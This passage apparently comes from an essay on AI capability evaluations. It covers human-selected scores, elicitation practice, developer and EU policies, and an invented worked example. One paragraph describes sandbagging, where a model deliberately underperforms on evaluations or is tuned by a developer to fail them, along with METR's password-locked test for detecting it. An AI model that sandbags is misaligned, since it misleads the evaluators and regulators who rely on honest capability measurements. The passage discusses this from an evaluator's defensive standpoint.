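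For the second claim, the human-selected score is a direct measurement, not a bound. It shows what one person achieved with the system. But "better" also requires a comparison with what people can do without the system. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes this comparison in "human uplift" studies. They test whether people do a task better with AI than with existing tools such as internet search (*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, 2024).

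The 2024 idea study was not an uplift study, because the human-written ideas used for comparison came from people other than Si. An uplift study would randomly assign researchers to pick from the AI's pool or to write their own ideas, and would give both groups the same number of hours.

The human-selected score is suggestive evidence for the third claim. It shows that the pool contained ideas that reviewers liked more than the ranker's picks, but not that a tool could have found them, because recognising them may have required knowledge that only Si had.

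### Why evaluators worry about underestimating a model

Safety evaluators care most about the third claim. After a company releases a model, people will keep finding better ways to use it, and a test that missed a dangerous ability can't be corrected in time. Evaluators therefore put effort into elicitation, which includes writing better prompts, giving the model tools, training it further, and sampling many answers. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

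The ranking of research ideas shows how easily evaluators can miss an ability. Wen and colleagues got GPT-4.1 to 77% accuracy by training it on the correct answers alone. Its accuracy was near 50% with the best of ten prompts, and 48% after training on its own written reasoning that had led to correct answers. An evaluator who had tried only those two methods would probably have concluded that GPT-4.1 couldn't learn the task.

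A model's score can also be too low because someone deliberately lowered it. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) mention the concern that a developer could tweak a model to fail the particular tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of its ability. The model might also underperform on its own, which researchers call sandbagging. METR suggests testing the evaluation on a model trained to perform badly unless it sees a password. A good evaluation should reveal that model's full ability without the password.

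Elicitation can also produce scores that are too high. UK AISI warns that this happens when evaluators use the same tasks to improve the model's performance and to test it. Human selection has an equivalent problem if the selector sees reviewers' scores before choosing.

### What the rules cover

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to elicitation methods that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenarios they are worried about, and match how they expect people to use the model.

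The Code's examples of elicitation include extra computing time per answer, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts, but not human selection. The matching rule arguably still covers human selection in some cases. If the scenario involves a group whose trained chemist would read through the model's suggestions, an evaluation without such a reader doesn't match that group's capabilities.

Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five outputs are too few to estimate an average with any precision, but random sampling makes it harder for a company to show regulators only its best or most harmless examples.

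Developers have their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as updated in December 2025, collects what seven of them had written about elicitation:

| Developer | Operative words |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | "scaffolding, finetuning, and expert prompting" |
| OpenAI | "the best presently-available scaffolds" |
| Google DeepMind | "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" |
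| Meta | "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" |
| Microsoft | "concerted efforts at capability elicitation" |
| Amazon | "maximal capability evaluations" |
| G42 | "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage" |

Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools, remember earlier steps or check its work. None of the passages in METR's collection mentions a person choosing among the model's outputs. Anthropic's "expert prompting" comes closest, but the expert improves the model's input rather than its output. The phrase also predates February 2026, when Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes.

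UK AISI comes closer to addressing human selection. Its list of elicitation techniques includes generating several responses and "choosing the best one", though it doesn't specify whether a person or a program chooses. UK AISI also notes that malicious users differ in how well they can "assess outputs", the skill a human selector adds, so it at least recognises that this skill affects risk. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, lists expert capability assessment as outside the scope of its best-practice document.

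#### Would METR allow a person to rerank?

METR's guidelines don't mention reranking, but they do cover when evaluators may repair a model's mistakes by hand. METR divides failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly every task, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators should repair these, even during the final test.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to reduce them on practice tasks, but must leave any that appear in the final test.
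- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that may cause trouble on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the model runs out of time. Evaluators can repair these during the test or try to fix them beforehand on practice tasks.

When a ranker passes over a good research idea, the failure seems real. METR counts a failure of disposition, such as giving up too early, as spurious only if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and fix it. Si needed to know the field to overrule the ranker, whereas the person who removed two GPT-3 propaganda articles that didn't make the intended claim needed only to read them carefully.

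Under METR's guidelines, an evaluator could improve the ranker on practice topics, but couldn't replace its final picks with an expert's and still count the result as the system's own score. This limit is sensible, though METR describes its categories as informed guesses that it has not tested. METR also acknowledges in its *autonomy evals guide* that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious.

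#### Best-of-many scores assume a selector

Some companies already report scores based on several attempts by the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about elicitation for one model each. Anthropic reported results from five attempts on long virology questions, and OpenAI from 12 attempts on hacking challenges. Google DeepMind used 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. The comparison found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

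Counting a task as solved when any one of several attempts succeeds assumes that the user can tell which attempt succeeded. This assumption is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether they got into the system. It is less realistic for a virology question, where a wrong answer may look as convincing as a right one.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. If it makes five independent attempts, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An expert who recognises every right answer would therefore choose one 67% of the time. A novice who picks one of the five at random would still be right only 20% of the time.

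A human-selected condition could measure where real users fall between those two figures, but the selector should resemble the user in the scenario. If a virologist selects the answers in a study of what novices could do, the result will probably be too high. UK AISI already applies the same principle to prompts. If the concern is harm from an inexperienced person, the prompts should reflect that person's limited experience.

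### Should safety decisions use generous estimates?

One side of this debate holds that evaluators should account for every plausible improvement to a model's performance, including better selection, because automatic rankers keep improving and users can choose among the outputs themselves. OpenAI takes a similar view of elicitation in general, calling any one-time effort "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, in a passage that METR quotes.

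The case for generous estimates also depends on the costs of being wrong. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm if the model turns out to be dangerous. It is worth taking whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 20. An evaluator can therefore reasonably act on a human-selected score while thinking the system probably can't reach it alone.

The opposing view is that assisted results inflate claims about AI. If people select the outputs and the headline credits the model, readers will expect the model to do equally well without help. Matthew Guzdial made this objection about the AI Scientist-v2's accepted paper. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* finds similar problems in existing comparisons between models and people. It reviews 115 human baselines (the results from people that researchers compare models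 with) and concludes that researchers often call models "super-human" when their baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support the claim.

Inflated claims can do harm even when the purpose is safety. A company might delay a useful product or spend money protecting against something its model can't do. If alarming results repeatedly depend on experts no attacker would have, people may also start to ignore those that don't depend on them.

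The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Someone deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know what people could plausibly do with it, but a claim about the AI's own ability needs a result without human help. A study can meet both needs by reporting both scores. Researchers can then base claims about the system on the AI-selected score, which excludes the expert's contribution, and a safety team can use the human-selected score to estimate how much more a skilled user, or an equally good ranker, might get from it.

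Reporting scores both with and without human selection doesn't settle how generous an evaluation should be. The human-selected score can still be too low, or too high for a scenario where the user has no expertise. And if a study's abstract gives only the higher score, many readers will never see the other one. Si and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because the main claim in their abstract, that AI ideas seemed more novel, held with and without human selection.

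I would therefore use the human-selected score in a safety decision only after someone has described a user who could do the same selecting.

### Why the score needs a date

A human-selected score can estimate what better automatic selection might achieve, but only until a better ranker or generator passes it, which can happen soon after a study comes out. The ranker that Wen and colleagues trained used GPT-4.1, which was released less than a year after the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Si and colleagues used in 2024.

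Some rules for evaluations already include time limits. Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite called for a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. It used calendar time because Anthropic had no good way to measure the improvements directly. Under the EU Code, developers must generally update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is about to replace it. They must update it sooner if changes such as further training, new tools or more computing time undermine their case that the risks are acceptable.

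Six months seems a reasonable limit for a human-selected score as well, although a new ranker could make it out of date in a week. Evaluators could also adjust the score in advance, as in METR's protocol, which has them raise a measured score to allow for elicitation that people may discover later. But that adjustment is hard to estimate for human selection, because the gap between a person and a ranker depends on both.

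Si and colleagues gave the exact model version they used, claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620, so other researchers know which model the result applies to. A date alone wouldn't identify it, since companies often offer several versions of a model under similar names.

### What to report

The following details would let readers judge a human-selected result for themselves:

- *Date and versions of the generator and ranker.* A newer version of either can exceed the human-selected score.
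- *Pool size after removing duplicates.* Near-copies give a selector almost nothing extra to choose from.
- *Number of ideas kept.* Keeping fewer ideas from the same pool makes a larger selection gain possible.
- *Who selected, and for how long.* The score includes the person's expertise, and their time is part of what the result cost.
- *What the selector could see.* Someone who knows the ranker's order may copy it, and someone who knows the review form may choose ideas to suit it.
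- *Blinding.* Reviewers who know which ideas came from the AI, or which ones an expert picked, may score them differently.
- *A second selector.* With only one, readers can't tell how much the result depends on that person.
- *A random draw from the pool.* This is the only direct way to see how much each selector improved on chance.
- *Overlap with the automatic ranking.* Ideas in both sets can't contribute to the gap, so the overlap shows how many ideas the gap depends on.
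- *A direct test between the selected sets.* Testing each set against human-written ideas doesn't show whether the two differ from each other.

The second selector and the random draw take the most resources because each needs its own reviews. If an evaluator has the resources for only one, the random draw is more useful for judging the model and the second selector for judging what people can do with it.

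### An invented evaluation

Suppose an evaluator tests version 2.1 of a model in January by asking it to propose ways to train language models faster. The model writes 3,000 ideas, and 400 remain after the evaluator removes duplicates. An automatic ranker based on the same model picks 40 of those.

Two engineers then each spend 60 hours, or nine minutes per proposal, picking 40 from the same 400. They can't see the ranker's order, each other's choices, the human-written ideas or the review form. The evaluator also draws 40 ideas at random and collects 40 written by other engineers, who spend six hours on each. Three reviewers score every idea from 1 to 10 without knowing its source.

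| Set of 40 ideas | Average score | Gain over random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 4.3 | – |
| Automatic ranker | 4.6 | +0.3 |
| First selector | 5.2 | +0.9 |
| Second selector | 5.0 | +0.7 |
| Human-written | 4.9 | – |

If the ideas' scores within each set have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the random draw happens to include four of the ranker's picks, the ranker's gain of 0.3 has a p-value of about 0.24. The ranker may then be no better than chance, though it might look useful without the random draw.

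The first selector and the ranker picked 12 of the same ideas, compared with the four expected by chance. The 0.6-point gap between their sets therefore comes from the other 28 ideas in each, which differ by an average of 0.6 × 40 ÷ 28, or about 0.86 points. The standard error of the gap is

(28/40) × 1.2 × √(2/28) ≈ 0.22

This gives a t statistic of about 2.7 (p ≈ 0.01) and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.15 to 1.05 points. The second selector chose 14 of the same ideas as the ranker and beat it by 0.4 points (p ≈ 0.07). The evidence that human selection helped is fairly good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain and seems to depend somewhat on who does the selecting.

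These results support the three claims to different degrees:

The ranker's picks scored 0.3 points lower than the human-written ideas, with a confidence interval from about 0.8 lower to 0.2 higher. The evaluator therefore can't claim that the system matches engineers unaided, but can't rule it out either.

The first selector's picks scored 0.3 points higher than the human-written ideas, but this difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.27). The selector spent 1.5 hours per idea kept, while the writers spent six hours per idea. The system may therefore help engineers get ideas of similar quality in a quarter of the time. The selectors and writers were different people, so an uplift study with random assignment could test this more reliably.

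**A better ranker could probably raise the system's score.** Two people working separately found ideas that scored higher than the ranker's picks. The scores are for proposals, though, so the evaluator would have to run the experiments to find out whether the ideas speed up training.

Suppose the evaluator had decided in advance to recommend extra safeguards if an average of 5.0 seemed achievable. The AI ranker's picks averaged 4.6, with a confidence interval that ends just below 5.0, so the evaluator would not recommend them based on that score alone. The human selectors' picks averaged 5.2 and 5.0. If the people who might misuse the model include engineers with 60 hours to spare, the evaluator should recommend the safeguards. The report should still give 4.6 as the system's unaided score.

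In July, the developer trains a new ranker on the results of earlier experiments and applies it to the same 400 ideas. Its 40 picks average 5.5 in a new blind review. Anyone who took 5.2 as the model's upper bound in January would now underestimate what the system can do without human help. Before relying on the new figure, the evaluator should have the July reviewers rescore some of January's ideas, because more generous reviewers could produce the same increase.
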